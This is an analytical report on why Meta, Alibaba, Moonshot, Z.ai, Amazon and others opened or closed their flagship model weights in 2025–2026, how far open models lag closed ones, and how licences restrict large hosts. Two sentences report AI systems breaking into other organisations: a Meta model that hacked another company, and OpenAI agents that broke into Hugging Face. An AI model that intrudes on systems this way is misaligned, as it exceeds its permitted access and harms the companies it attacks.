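| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Open |
| Muse Wonder | By mid-October 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Open |

Meta has therefore not returned to its 2024 policy, under which its flagship, Llama 3.1 405B, was open from the start. Muse Spark Open arrived after a delay and ranks below the current flagship. The delay adds to the lag, because even if a closed Muse model led the world on its first day, an open version released 71 days later would start at least 71 days behind.

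Kitson contrasts the decision on Wonder with Zuckerberg's warnings about companies that keep their best models secret. The decision doesn't necessarily contradict those warnings, because a company can let people use a model without giving them the weights. But closed access leaves Meta in control of the model, which is in tension with Zuckerberg's wish to distribute power.

### Why Meta closed its flagship

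Safety was probably a real reason, but it doesn't explain the timing well. Zuckerberg had raised the possibility in 2024, and the chemical and biological results gave Meta something specific to worry about. But his 2025 letter was about superintelligence, whereas Muse Spark was not even the best model on the market. Meta admitted at launch that the model had gaps in coding and long tasks.

Six months later, Meta released the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark Open. Meta says it gave the model additional safety training and that the model met its thresholds for release. Either the training solved the problem or Meta had become willing to accept more risk. A full evaluation would help to settle which, especially if it covered malicious fine-tuning, but Meta published a model card with the weights and promised the full report "soon". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* commits the company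 to updating its risk report promptly when a closed model becomes an open one.

A serious incident did not stop Meta's partial return to open release. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Zuckerberg's August essay came days after a Meta model hacked another company.

Cost is a weaker explanation, because closing the model was not going to pay for the data centres soon. Meta's capital spending was growing fast, from an expected $66–72 billion in 2025 to $115–135 billion in 2026, the range Quartz gives, and the JPMorgan analyst framed his question about open source around earning a return on that investment. But Susan Li, the finance chief, said on the same call that she did not expect generative AI to add much to revenue in 2025 or 2026.

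Meta was also under more pressure for cash when it returned to open release than when it first signalled caution. On 30 July 2026, less than two weeks before Muse Glimmer came out, Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta earnings reveal cash flow drops 91%* that free cash flow had fallen by 91 per cent. It had been $8.5 billion in the second quarter of 2025, so a fall of that size would leave less than $800 million. This timing makes it less likely that a shortage of money had driven Meta to close its models. Its main business was still healthy, with $59.36 billion of advertising revenue in a quarter, according to PPC Land.

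Competition fits the sequence better. Meta became cautious within four months of Llama 4's failure, just as it was paying for a new laboratory, and Zuckerberg told investors that he worried about helping competitors. The new laboratory also had methods to protect, which Meta said could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Published weights reveal a model's architecture, which Meta withheld, though not the whole training method.

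His point about size is less convincing. Moonshot published Kimi K3 a year later with 2.8 trillion parameters, more than Behemoth would have had. Customers who couldn't run it themselves could rent access from a hosting company.

The competitive explanation also has a problem. A company that trails the frontier should lose little by publishing, and Meta still trailed in April 2026. The closure makes more sense if Meta was protecting a business it hoped to build. *Life After Llama* interprets the API preview as a move to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* mentions that by August developers could use Muse Spark through Meta's own API. Once Meta charges for access, the business argument in the 2024 letter no longer fully holds.

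### Why it came back

Chinese competition can explain the urgency of Meta's return to open release better than its plan to return. Meta promised open Muse models in April 2026, three months before Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July. By 10 August, Zuckerberg was writing that American open models should be the best in the world.

Meta also benefits from its rivals' open models. According to Quartz, it used some of them, including Alibaba's Qwen, to help train Muse Spark. Meta therefore has reason to want such models to stay available, whether or not it publishes its own.

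The case for policy influence rests on Zuckerberg's requests in an August essay. He wanted Washington to protect the principle that a model may learn from other models' outputs, ease restrictions on the training data American developers can use, and avoid restricting foreign open models. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for help against distillation and Chinese open models. Zuckerberg would have struggled to speak for American open models while Meta had no current one, and Meta released Muse Glimmer on the same day as the essay. Nolan describes the essay as part of a coordinated campaign that included a July opinion piece in the Wall Street Journal.

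Policy can't be the whole explanation for the release of Muse Spark Open, because a small model would have been enough for a gesture. Meta also arranged for several companies to host the model and adapted it to processors from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia. Nor does policy explain why Meta closed Muse Spark in April.

Nolan suggests that Meta wanted to reassure investors and regain momentum after falling short of OpenAI and Anthropic. Openness is a cheap way for a company in that position to stand out. Meta's decision to give away a version of Muse Spark while keeping a stronger model fits this reading, because it limited the sales Meta put at risk.

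Competitive position therefore explains more of Meta's decisions than any other single factor. It fits the company's caution after Llama 4, the closed launch of its new laboratory's first model, and the decision to open Muse Spark but not Wonder. Safety concerns probably delayed the release of the weights, and the policy debate probably determined when Meta announced its return to open release. These judgements rest on public statements by Meta, which has an interest in how people see it, and internal records could change them.

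### What one funder's reversal can show

Meta's case shows that a major funder can stop releasing open models with little warning. Sixteen months passed between Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer. In the summer of 2025, Zuckerberg expected to keep publishing leading open models, and Meta had two more versions of Llama in development. A company that chose Llama for those reasons would have planned badly. *Life After Llama* calls Meta's withdrawal a significant loss for developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama. They kept the weights they had but had to find another source of improvements.

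The case also shows how little outsiders can do about such a decision. Zuckerberg still controls most of the votes in the company. Under Meta's framework, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approves a model for release. Since August, Meta has also been giving its board the power to approve the safety criteria and review whether each release meets them. These arrangements can stop Meta from publishing a dangerous model, but they don't require it to publish models that are safe.

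Meta's retreat is much weaker evidence about what would happen if the leading open developer quit, because Meta had already lost that position when it withdrew. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot kept publishing, and Epoch AI estimated that open models were about four months behind the frontier in early 2026, close to their average since 2023. Losing Moonshot in December 2026 would set open models back more, because the next-best open model is far behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on several difficult tests. Meta's absence affected organisations that can't use Chinese models more, since they had fewer alternatives.

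One company's history is not enough to estimate how likely another is to stop releasing open models. Meta pays for its models with advertising revenue, and its founder can change its strategy almost alone. Alibaba expects open models to bring customers to its cloud, while Moonshot has to satisfy investors. Meta's possible motives are also hard to separate, because a weak model, a new laboratory, rising spending and growing safety concerns all came within about a year. Comparing Meta with developers that faced only some of these pressures would better show which ones matter.

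## Release decisions at Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Mistral and newer entrants

Alibaba and Mistral, like Meta, have moved between open and closed releases of their flagship models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai kept releasing their main models openly through 2025 and 2026.

The table lists the best-known flagships of those two years. The delay is the time between a model's first sale and the publication of its weights.

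| Developer | Flagship | Launched | Weights | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | Open | None |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | Open | None |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | May 2025 | Closed | – |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Open | None |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed | – |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | None |
| Mistral | Large 3 | December 2025 | Open | None |
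| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | Open | None |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | 12 February 2026 | Open | None |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5-397B | 16 February 2026 | Open | None |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.6-Plus | April 2026 | Closed | – |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Closed | – |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | Open | None |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | 24 April 2026 | Open | None |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | By July 2026 | Closed | – |
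| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Open | None |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | Mid-July 2026 | Open | Under a month |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | 3 August 2026 | Open | 9 days |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August 2026 | Open | 71 days |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | Open | 11 days |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | By mid-October 2026 | Closed | – |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | Open | 12 days |
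| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | Closed | – |
| Amazon | Ergo | 1 December 2026 | Open | None |

Before July 2026, developers published the weights of every open flagship in the table at launch. Since then, the Chinese developers have sold access to each new flagship for at least a week before publishing its weights. This gives them a short period as the only seller and time to run safety tests.

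Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale 52 days after the closed model it matched, and Moonshot released the weights 12 days later, which put them 64 days behind. If Moonshot had waited 71 days, as Meta did with Muse Spark 1.2, the weights would have been 123 days behind.

### Alibaba's one open Max model

Alibaba started Max, its top tier of Qwen models, in January 2025 and at first sold Max models only through its own services, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. By November 2026 it had launched at least six Max models and released the weights of one, Qwen3.8-Max. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts the closed Qwen4-Max with earlier Qwen flagships, but within the Max line the contrast holds only for Qwen3.8-Max.

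For a while, Alibaba's closed models mattered little because its open ones soon caught up. Qwen3-Max, a closed model with a trillion parameters, came out in September 2025. Five months later, Alibaba released the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B, which Raschka found outperformed Qwen3-Max across Alibaba's own benchmarks with well under half the parameters.

In the spring of 2026, Alibaba launched three closed models in a single week, according to Hwang's summary of a South China Morning Post report. They included the coding model Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni, which handles text, images, audio and video. Qwen3.5-Omni's predecessor had been open. The release log kept by Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists only two open models from the 3.6 generation, with 27 billion and 35 billion parameters.

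Alibaba's cloud division said it kept Omni closed because Hugging Face downloads showed less developer interest in that series. This may be true of Omni, but it can't explain why Qwen3.6-Plus was closed too, since developers had built more models from Qwen than from Google's and Meta's models combined. Chujie Zheng, a Qwen researcher, gave a different reason, saying that building the best possible flagship always came first and that publishing smaller, less competitive models was neither very important nor urgent.

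The Financial Times' *China’s Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI* reports that senior managers had been pressing Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen team, about the resources that went into open models. The pressure grew when MiniMax, Z.ai and Moonshot released models around the lunar new year that beat Qwen at coding. A person familiar with Alibaba's strategy said the team had paid too much attention to benchmark rankings and open source, "which doesn't provide value for the cloud business". The Decoder adds that Alibaba's cloud business faced strong competition from ByteDance, which has always kept its models closed.

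That remark contradicts Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, who says open models earn money by bringing customers to Alibaba's cloud. Both accounts may be partly right, since Alibaba has published no figures on how many users of its open models also pay for its cloud services. If managers concluded that too few did, Alibaba had lost much of its business reason for opening its best models. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* interprets the next closed flagship as a sign that Alibaba wanted revenue from its top models more than it wanted wide use. Alibaba had also begun to charge for Qwen Code, its command-line coding tool.

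Alibaba then reversed itself. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, and within days Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max at a conference in Shanghai. Alibaba (2026) put the model on sale on 3 August and promised to release the weights the following week. It did so on 12 August, according to Qwen's log.

The Qwen model that Alibaba offers for download is more limited than the version it sells. According to Qwen's model card, the open version is text-only, while the paid version also accepts images and video and includes built-in tools. The paid version takes a million tokens of text by default, compared with about 262,000 for the open one, though users can extend the latter to roughly a million. Large commercial users also face special terms. TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) had reported that Alibaba would ask them for a share of their revenue.

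Qwen4-Max followed on 16 November. According to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), Alibaba promised only smaller Qwen4 models in the launch post and didn't mention releasing the Max model's weights. So it gave no reason for keeping the model closed.

Alibaba more likely withheld Qwen4-Max's weights to keep other hosts from selling its cheapest strong model than to protect a new design. It charges $4.50 per million output tokens, and rivals with the weights could try to undercut that. Publishing Qwen3.8-Max gave little away because it was an enlarged version of Qwen3.5, whose architecture was already public. Qwen4-Max has a new architecture that activates 71 billion parameters per token instead of 95 billion, and the average cost of a task on Alibaba's internal test of office work fell from $4.43 to $1.67. But competitors will be able to study the new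 design even without Qwen4-Max's weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the smaller open models will use the same technologies.

Alibaba's competitive position doesn't explain well why it kept Qwen4-Max closed. A company that trails should lose little by publishing its model, and Qwen4-Max trailed. It led on 4 of the 16 benchmarks in Alibaba's launch post. On Terminal-Bench 4.0 it scored 48.5, while Kimi K3.1, which anyone could already download, scored 67.2. Alibaba was in a similar position three months earlier, in August, when it opened Qwen3.8-Max despite being slightly behind.

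Alibaba's record looks much like Meta's. Both companies changed the leadership of their AI teams, then closed their best models while looking for revenue. In the second half of 2026, both published a strong model while keeping a stronger one closed. Neither needs AI sales to survive. The similarity somewhat supports a commercial explanation of Meta's retreat, since Alibaba did not give safety as the reason for closing its models.

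### Developers that kept publishing

Many observers expected other Chinese developers to follow Alibaba toward closed models. A Bloomberg Opinion column in the Taipei Times (2026) on 19 April argued that charging for closed models could help companies escape ruinous price competition, though it expected the change to be gradual. The column called DeepSeek the next real test. Five days later, DeepSeek released V4-Pro and published the weights. DeepSeek then raised its prices in August, which showed that a developer can charge more for a model while keeping it open.

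Z.ai seemed more likely to stop releasing its weights. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, told investors in the spring that customers who had planned to run open models on their own servers were moving to its paid API, and that the company no longer needed open source to become known abroad. Yet Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 in June with weights under the permissive MIT licence, according to SemiAnalysis, and GLM-5.3 in August. In July it had said it would not pursue short-term earnings from AI applications, according to Semafor's *Zhipu AI bucks Hong Kong tech rout* (2026).

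Executives' comments about open release have not reliably predicted what their companies do next. Zhang's comments suggested a closure that had not happened by August. In July 2025 Zuckerberg told investors that Meta's thinking had not particularly changed, but its next flagship was closed. In the spring, people at Alibaba gave reasons for closing models, but the company opened a Max model in the summer. Dated promises are more useful to customers who depend on the next release. Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot each announced when weights would appear in the second half of 2026, and each met the date.

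Moonshot has the most to lose from closing its models, because it has become known for having the best open model. But it earns its money by selling access, so in theory its free weights compete with its product. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model on 23 October and promised the full weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face. Moonshot also sells a version that runs two to three times as fast, but it doesn't sell a more capable closed model.

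Kimi K3.1 Pro was comparatively cheap to release because Moonshot made it by training Kimi K3 further. The next test of Moonshot's willingness to release weights will be a model that needs a new and larger pre-training run, because Moonshot will have spent more on it and will have more reason to keep the sales for itself.

### Changes for safety

Fears of hacking have led these developers to alter or delay releases, but so far have not led them to cancel any. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot announced limits on Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability when it introduced the model, before it published the weights. Moonshot reduced that ability by removing hacking material from the training data, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

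*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Z.ai's plan to withhold the model's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. Z.ai released the weights on 25 August, three days before its deadline, according to *GLM-5.3*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had warned on 17 August that open models with hacking skills close to the best would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models and benefits if others stop releasing weights, but it also had direct experience of the danger, because its own agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier.

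Alibaba also removed data that would have improved Qwen4-Max's attack skills, and trained the model to handle questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons more safely. It then kept the weights closed, while Moonshot took a similar precaution and published its weights. Removing dangerous data therefore makes a release easier to defend, but a company still needs a business reason to publish.

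### Mistral in both directions

Mistral has changed how it releases its models more than once. It published the weights of Mistral Large 2 in July 2024 but charged for commercial use. In May 2025 it launched Medium 3 as a closed model, and in December 2025 it published Large 3 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

A small company can evidently keep a strong model's weights private and still release other models openly. Mistral also has a commercial reason to return to open release, because many European companies and governments want to run models on machines they control. Mistral could train Large 3 in Europe with European money, but it is not fully independent of other developers. Raschka notes that the model adopted the architecture of DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company had published.

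### Whether new entrants replace those that leave

A developer's withdrawal from open releases does less harm if another developer starts publishing models of the same quality. OpenAI and Google release open models, but they have a strong reason to keep them short of the frontier, because an open model as good as their paid ones would cost either company far more in sales than it would cost Nvidia. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later. Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss-120b took about a thirteenth as much training compute as GPT-5, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Google sells Gemini and openly releases Gemma, a family of small models related to it.

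The table shows which developers hold something better back.

| Developer | Open model | Stronger closed model of its own |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | Yes, the GPT series |
| Google | Gemma | Yes, Gemini |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open | Yes, Muse Wonder |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | Yes, Qwen4-Max |
| Amazon | Ergo | Unclear |
| Nvidia | Nemotron | None on sale |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | None on sale |
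| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | None on sale |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | None on sale |

Nvidia has no closed flagship model whose sales an open release could hurt, so it could publish the best model it can build. It has the money to replace a developer that stops releasing open weights, and could do so if it decides that a frontier model would sell enough chips.

Llama's replacements came mainly from China during Meta's absence, and no American newcomer took Meta's place at the top. Arcee AI, an American start-up, published its 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large in January 2026. Its base model performed almost identically to that of GLM-4.5, a Z.ai model that GLM-4.7 had already replaced. Raschka suspects Arcee chose this comparison because few developers still publish base models, so it may not show Trinity at its worst or best. But Kimi K2.5, which came out the same day as Trinity, was clearly stronger.

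Amazon's Ergo is a more serious entrant. Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's work on AI models, said customers wanted to move work to open models but found only a few suitable ones, mostly from China, and worried about "continuity of supply, security and new regulations" (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*). So Amazon appears to see a market among customers who fear that current suppliers will stop releasing open models or that governments will cut them off. If other companies see the same market, each supplier that withdraws gives them more reason to enter.

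Demand for open models also seems to be growing among larger companies. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, cites figures from Databricks, a data company whose gateway passes customers' requests to AI models. Open models' share of the gateway's tokens rose from 7.3 per cent in July 2026 to 30.9 per cent in November. A few heavy users may explain part of the rise, but Databricks' customers are closer to ordinary businesses than OpenRouter's are.

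Amazon's reasons for publishing are similar to those Tsai gave for Alibaba. It rents out machines, offers Ergo on them at $3 per million output tokens, and runs the model on its own Trainium chips. Alibaba had the same arrangement but still stopped releasing its flagship models openly. Amazon also has a large stake in Anthropic and resells Claude, so a free model that took much business from Claude would hurt Amazon's investment. Amazon has published one model of this quality, and nobody yet knows whether it will publish the next.

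### How much depends on Moonshot

One way to measure dependence on a developer's model is to leave that model out and calculate the lag again. On the figures that Raschka gives for 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Without it, Ergo would still be available, so the lag would be at most 177 days:

dependence on Kimi K3.1 Pro ≤ 177 − 93 = 84 days

The loss is an upper limit because Raschka gives scores only for the overall leader and the American leader. If another Chinese model scored between them, the loss would be smaller. Leaving out Ergo instead would not change the overall lag.

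The same calculation for 30 November, the day before Ergo came out, has to use a different model, Kimi K3. That model was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in late July. Four months later the lag had grown to about 220 days because closed models kept their lead.

| Date | Lag with Kimi K3.1 Pro | Lag without it | Next model counted | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2026 | 90 days | At most about 220 days | Kimi K3 | At most about 130 days |
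| 3 December 2026 | 93 days | At most 177 days | Ergo | At most 84 days |

Based on these limits, Amazon's one release cut dependence on Kimi K3.1 Pro by around a third. The true reduction could be smaller, because a model such as GLM-5.3 may already have been better than Kimi K3.

The November figure still depends on Moonshot, which made both models. Judging by the August scores, another company might have released a comparable model. That month, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 both scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max scored 58. The best open score at the end of August would therefore have been the same to the nearest point without Moonshot, and two points lower without both Moonshot and Z.ai.

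Those August points can't be combined with Raschka's, because they come from an index whose tests change. Qwen3.7-Max scored 56.6 on a version with ten tests and 47 on a later one with nine. Qwen3.8-Max scored 58 on the later version, a gain of 11 points, but comparing that score with 56.6 would make the gain look like only 1.4.

The calculation also assumes that Kimi K3.1 Pro had never come out. If Moonshot instead stopped publishing now, people would keep the model they have. If the other open developers stayed 177 days behind closed models, they would match Kimi K3.1 Pro around 25 February 2027. The open lag would grow from 93 days to 177 over the twelve weeks before that date and then stop growing, which would give customers time to notice and adjust.

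### What the calculation leaves out

By this measure DeepSeek contributes nothing in December 2026, since removing its models would leave the best open score unchanged. Yet much of the field builds on its work. Moonshot's K2 and K2.5 are scaled-up versions of the DeepSeek-V3 architecture. Z.ai's GLM-5 uses two of DeepSeek's methods for processing long texts with less computation, and Ant Group's Ling 2.5 uses one of them. If DeepSeek had never published, these companies would have needed other designs, and all of their models might have come later.

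Lambert counts this sharing as a strength of the Chinese developers, but it also makes them depend on one another. A developer that stopped explaining its methods could slow the others even if it kept publishing weights.

Rivalry also affects release decisions. Alibaba has opened only one Max model, Qwen3.8-Max, and did so just after Moonshot had taken the lead among open developers. Without Kimi K3, Alibaba might have kept it closed, and the open field would have lost two strong models instead of one. But if Moonshot quit, Z.ai or Alibaba could win attention with a weaker model, which might encourage them to publish.

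Lambert expects the crowded market for open-weight models to push many small and medium-sized developers towards niches or other lines of business, because customers try only a few of the models on offer. The strongest developers would probably remain, but fewer others would be left to replace them.

### Separate motives and shared pressures

Many releasers offer the most protection when their decisions are unrelated. In an invented example, five developers each have a 20 per cent chance of stopping in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all five stop is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent. If there is also a 5 per cent chance of an event that stops all five at once, the chance of losing them all rises to just over 5 per cent, more than 150 times as high. A sixth developer would hardly change that figure if the same event would stop it too.

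Release decisions in 2026 do not look independent. Alibaba launched its closed models around the start of April and Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April, though DeepSeek and Moonshot both published flagships that month. Between mid-July and late August, Moonshot, Meta, Alibaba and Z.ai all published notable models, and MiniMax published a video generator on the day Alibaba announced Qwen3.8-Max. With so few decisions, some clustering is likely by chance, but the summer releases are consistent with companies responding to each other.

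Lack of money could push several developers towards closed models. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* argues that Chinese companies can't match the tens of billions of dollars that leading American companies spend, and need closed models to earn revenue and attract investors. Small open models help them find customers abroad, but won't pay for gigawatt data centres. The argument was too pessimistic about the following months, when the same companies published several of their best models. The financial pressure remains, however, because each generation has cost more to train and Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax all depend on investors.

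Access to chips is another shared pressure, and it could either discourage or encourage open release. TechNode carried reports in November that Oracle had cancelled a $7 billion lease of AI chips to Tencent under American pressure, and that DeepSeek planned to train its next model on Huawei's processors. A developer with too few chips may fall behind or keep its capacity for paying customers. But Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who thinks the restrictions encouraged open release. In his view, Chinese companies couldn't compete on computing power, so they built efficient models and gave them away to attract developers. If he is right, better access to chips might lead to fewer open models.

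Amazon, Nvidia and Meta don't share these problems, since they have other income and can buy chips. Ergo matters most if Chinese developers stop publishing. If all of them had stopped and their existing models had somehow vanished, the lag on 3 December would have been at most 177 days, the same limit as for losing Kimi K3.1 Pro alone. Three days earlier, an organisation restricted to American open models was at least 174 days behind, and possibly much further. Before December, a shock confined to China could therefore have done far more damage than the loss of one company.

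A serious attack carried out with an open model could affect Chinese and American developers at the same time, even if they have different sources of funding. Governments might restrict releases, and companies might withhold models voluntarily. Moonshot, Z.ai and Meta have each already changed or delayed a release because of what a model might help people do.

The supply of open-weight models is therefore more reliable than any single developer's commitment, and the withdrawals by Meta and Alibaba did not clearly lengthen the average lag. But the supply is much more vulnerable to pressures that several developers share. Meta and Alibaba, which have the safest incomes, have been the most willing to keep their best models closed. The developers that publish their best models include Moonshot and Z.ai, which depend on continued funding from investors. Amazon could break that pattern, but only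 if it keeps publishing models after its first.

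## Licence terms and government rules on release

Developers that publish strong models now often restrict who may sell access to them. In the second half of 2026, Moonshot, Alibaba, Meta and Amazon each released a leading open-weight model under a licence that requires larger hosting companies to negotiate before offering it. These licences may help fund the next model, but they also make larger hosts depend on contracts, which a government can forbid more easily than downloads.

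### Licences that leave hosts free

Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence. Anyone may run the model, change it, pass it on or sell access to it, however large their business. People who redistribute it must include the licence, keep the copyright notices and mark the files they changed. Users also receive a licence to the contributors' patents on the work, which they lose if they sue anyone claiming that the work infringes a patent. The copyright grant is perpetual and irrevocable, so Meta can't later start charging for copies of this version.

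*Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) quotes Amanda Brock, head of the British open-technology group OpenUK, who calls the licence for Meta's Muse Glimmer "a true open source licence without any commercial restrictions" and markedly different from Llama's. She adds that Glimmer still isn't fully open source, because Meta released the weights without the training data and code. Customers who use the model on another company's machines may also have to accept that company's terms. For example, Nvidia's developer page, *Muse Glimmer*, lists Apache 2.0 for the base model but applies Nvidia's own terms to its hosted trial.

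The old Llama licence let nearly everyone use the models free of charge, but a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, which Meta could refuse. Meta counted users in the month before each version came out, so a company that passed the limit later did not need permission for that version. Very few companies have that many users, so the clause affected almost no hosting companies, but it let Meta stop its largest rivals from using the models.

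Moonshot began with an even lighter condition. In July 2025 it added a paragraph to the permissive MIT licence for Kimi K2, which Willison (2026) quotes in *27th July 2026*. No one had to pay or ask permission, but a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently.

### Licences that make hosts ask

A year later Moonshot added a condition that affects far more companies. The licence in Moonshot's *Kimi-K3* defines "Model as a Service" as giving outsiders access to a language model, or to fine-tuning, in a way that lets them control the inputs, parameters or training data. A company that runs such a business, or has an affiliate that does, needs an agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially if the group's combined revenue passes $20 million in any twelve consecutive months. The condition also covers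 modified versions, so a host can't avoid it by fine-tuning the model first.

The revenue count includes everything a corporate group sells, so a telecoms group with billions in revenue and a tiny hosting subsidiary needs an agreement even if it would earn only a few thousand dollars from Kimi K3.

Under the licence, a product with the model built into a particular feature doesn't count as a model service, and neither does a marketplace that only relays requests to other hosts. Internal use is also exempt from the conditions on hosting and naming, provided the company doesn't make the model, its outputs or its capabilities available to outsiders. A hospital could therefore run Kimi K3 for its own staff without paying. Read literally, though, the licence would require a large cloud company such as Google to get Moonshot's agreement before building Kimi K3 into a phone app, because Google sells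 access to models elsewhere.

The licences for other recent models have similar conditions, though they don't cover the same activities.

| Model | Licence | Who needs a separate deal | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | Nobody | Nothing |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | Nobody | Nothing |
| Kimi K2 | Modified MIT | Nobody | Nothing |
| Llama 4 | Llama licence | Companies with over 700 million monthly users | Any use |
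| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max licence | Companies with over $50 million in revenue in any 12 months | Selling a model service or "AI work assistant" |
| Muse Spark Open | Muse Model License | Companies with over $20 million in yearly revenue | Offering the model as a service |
| Amazon Ergo | Ergo licence | Groups with over $20 million in revenue in any 12 months | Offering the model as a service |
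| Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 licence | Groups that run a model service and have over $20 million in revenue in any 12 months | Any commercial use except internal use |

Amazon's condition is narrower than Moonshot's. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), a large host needs Amazon's agreement to offer Ergo as a model service. Anyone else may run, modify, fine-tune and redistribute Ergo for free, subject to an acceptable-use policy. Meta says the Muse Model License has limited commercial terms that let many developers use the model for free.

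Alibaba's threshold is higher, but its condition also covers applications. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that both model services and "AI work assistants" need a separate licence once their revenue passes $50 million. Alibaba sells its own assistants, so the condition gives it influence over competitors in both markets. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that products above the same thresholds Moonshot uses must also credit the model. Before the release, TechNode reported that Alibaba wanted a share of large users' revenue. Forkast describes the final licence as requiring those users to negotiate, which leaves the size of any share open.

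### A host with $50 million in revenue

Suppose an independent hosting company runs models for other businesses through an API. It took in exactly $50 million over the past twelve months and has never taken in more in a year.

A small hosting company can serve Muse Glimmer, Qwen3.8-27B and the Kimi K2 models without asking permission. It can also serve Llama 4, because it has far fewer than 700 million users. Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and policy, confirms that the requirement for hosts to make a deal was new with Kimi K3.

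A company with annual revenue of $50 million needs permission to serve Kimi K3, Muse Spark Open and Ergo, because its revenue is two and a half times the limit in their licences. It may serve Qwen3.8-Max today, but will need a licence from Alibaba if its revenue over any twelve months exceeds $50 million. Kimi K3.1 Pro's page on Hugging Face lists a separate licence named after that model. If Moonshot kept the hosting condition from Kimi K3, the company also needs permission to serve K3.1 Pro, the best open model available.

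The company could avoid negotiations by choosing GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released under the MIT licence. But GLM-5.2 is older and less capable than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a host that wants to offer newer capabilities has good reason to sign an agreement.

### How the terms affect competition

Developers have aimed these conditions at the companies best placed to compete with them. Unlike a person running a model at home, Amazon, Google and Microsoft can take many customers from Moonshot because they already have the machines and business contracts. A $20 million limit also applies to much smaller hosts. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" and suggests that almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

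Kimi K3's licence charges small users nothing, but they may pay indirectly. Few of them can afford to run the model themselves, as Outlook Business notes, and a host that owes Moonshot money will try to recover it from customers who rent access.

Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants* cites people familiar with the talks who said Moonshot wanted up to 30 per cent of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from Kimi K3 services. The companies had not reached an agreement as of August 2026. If a host must hand over a share *s* of its revenue, the lowest price that covers its costs is:

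lowest price = cost of serving the model / (1 − *s*)

If the licence takes 30 per cent of a host's revenue, a host that could break even at $2 per million tokens would need to charge $2.86, or 43 per cent more. In the earlier invented example, the closed developer could then also raise its price for sorting invoices from $2 to $2.86, because the open model's price limits what it can charge. The open model's developer would collect $0.86 per million tokens from its hosts' customers, and its closed competitor would gain the same amount without owning the model.

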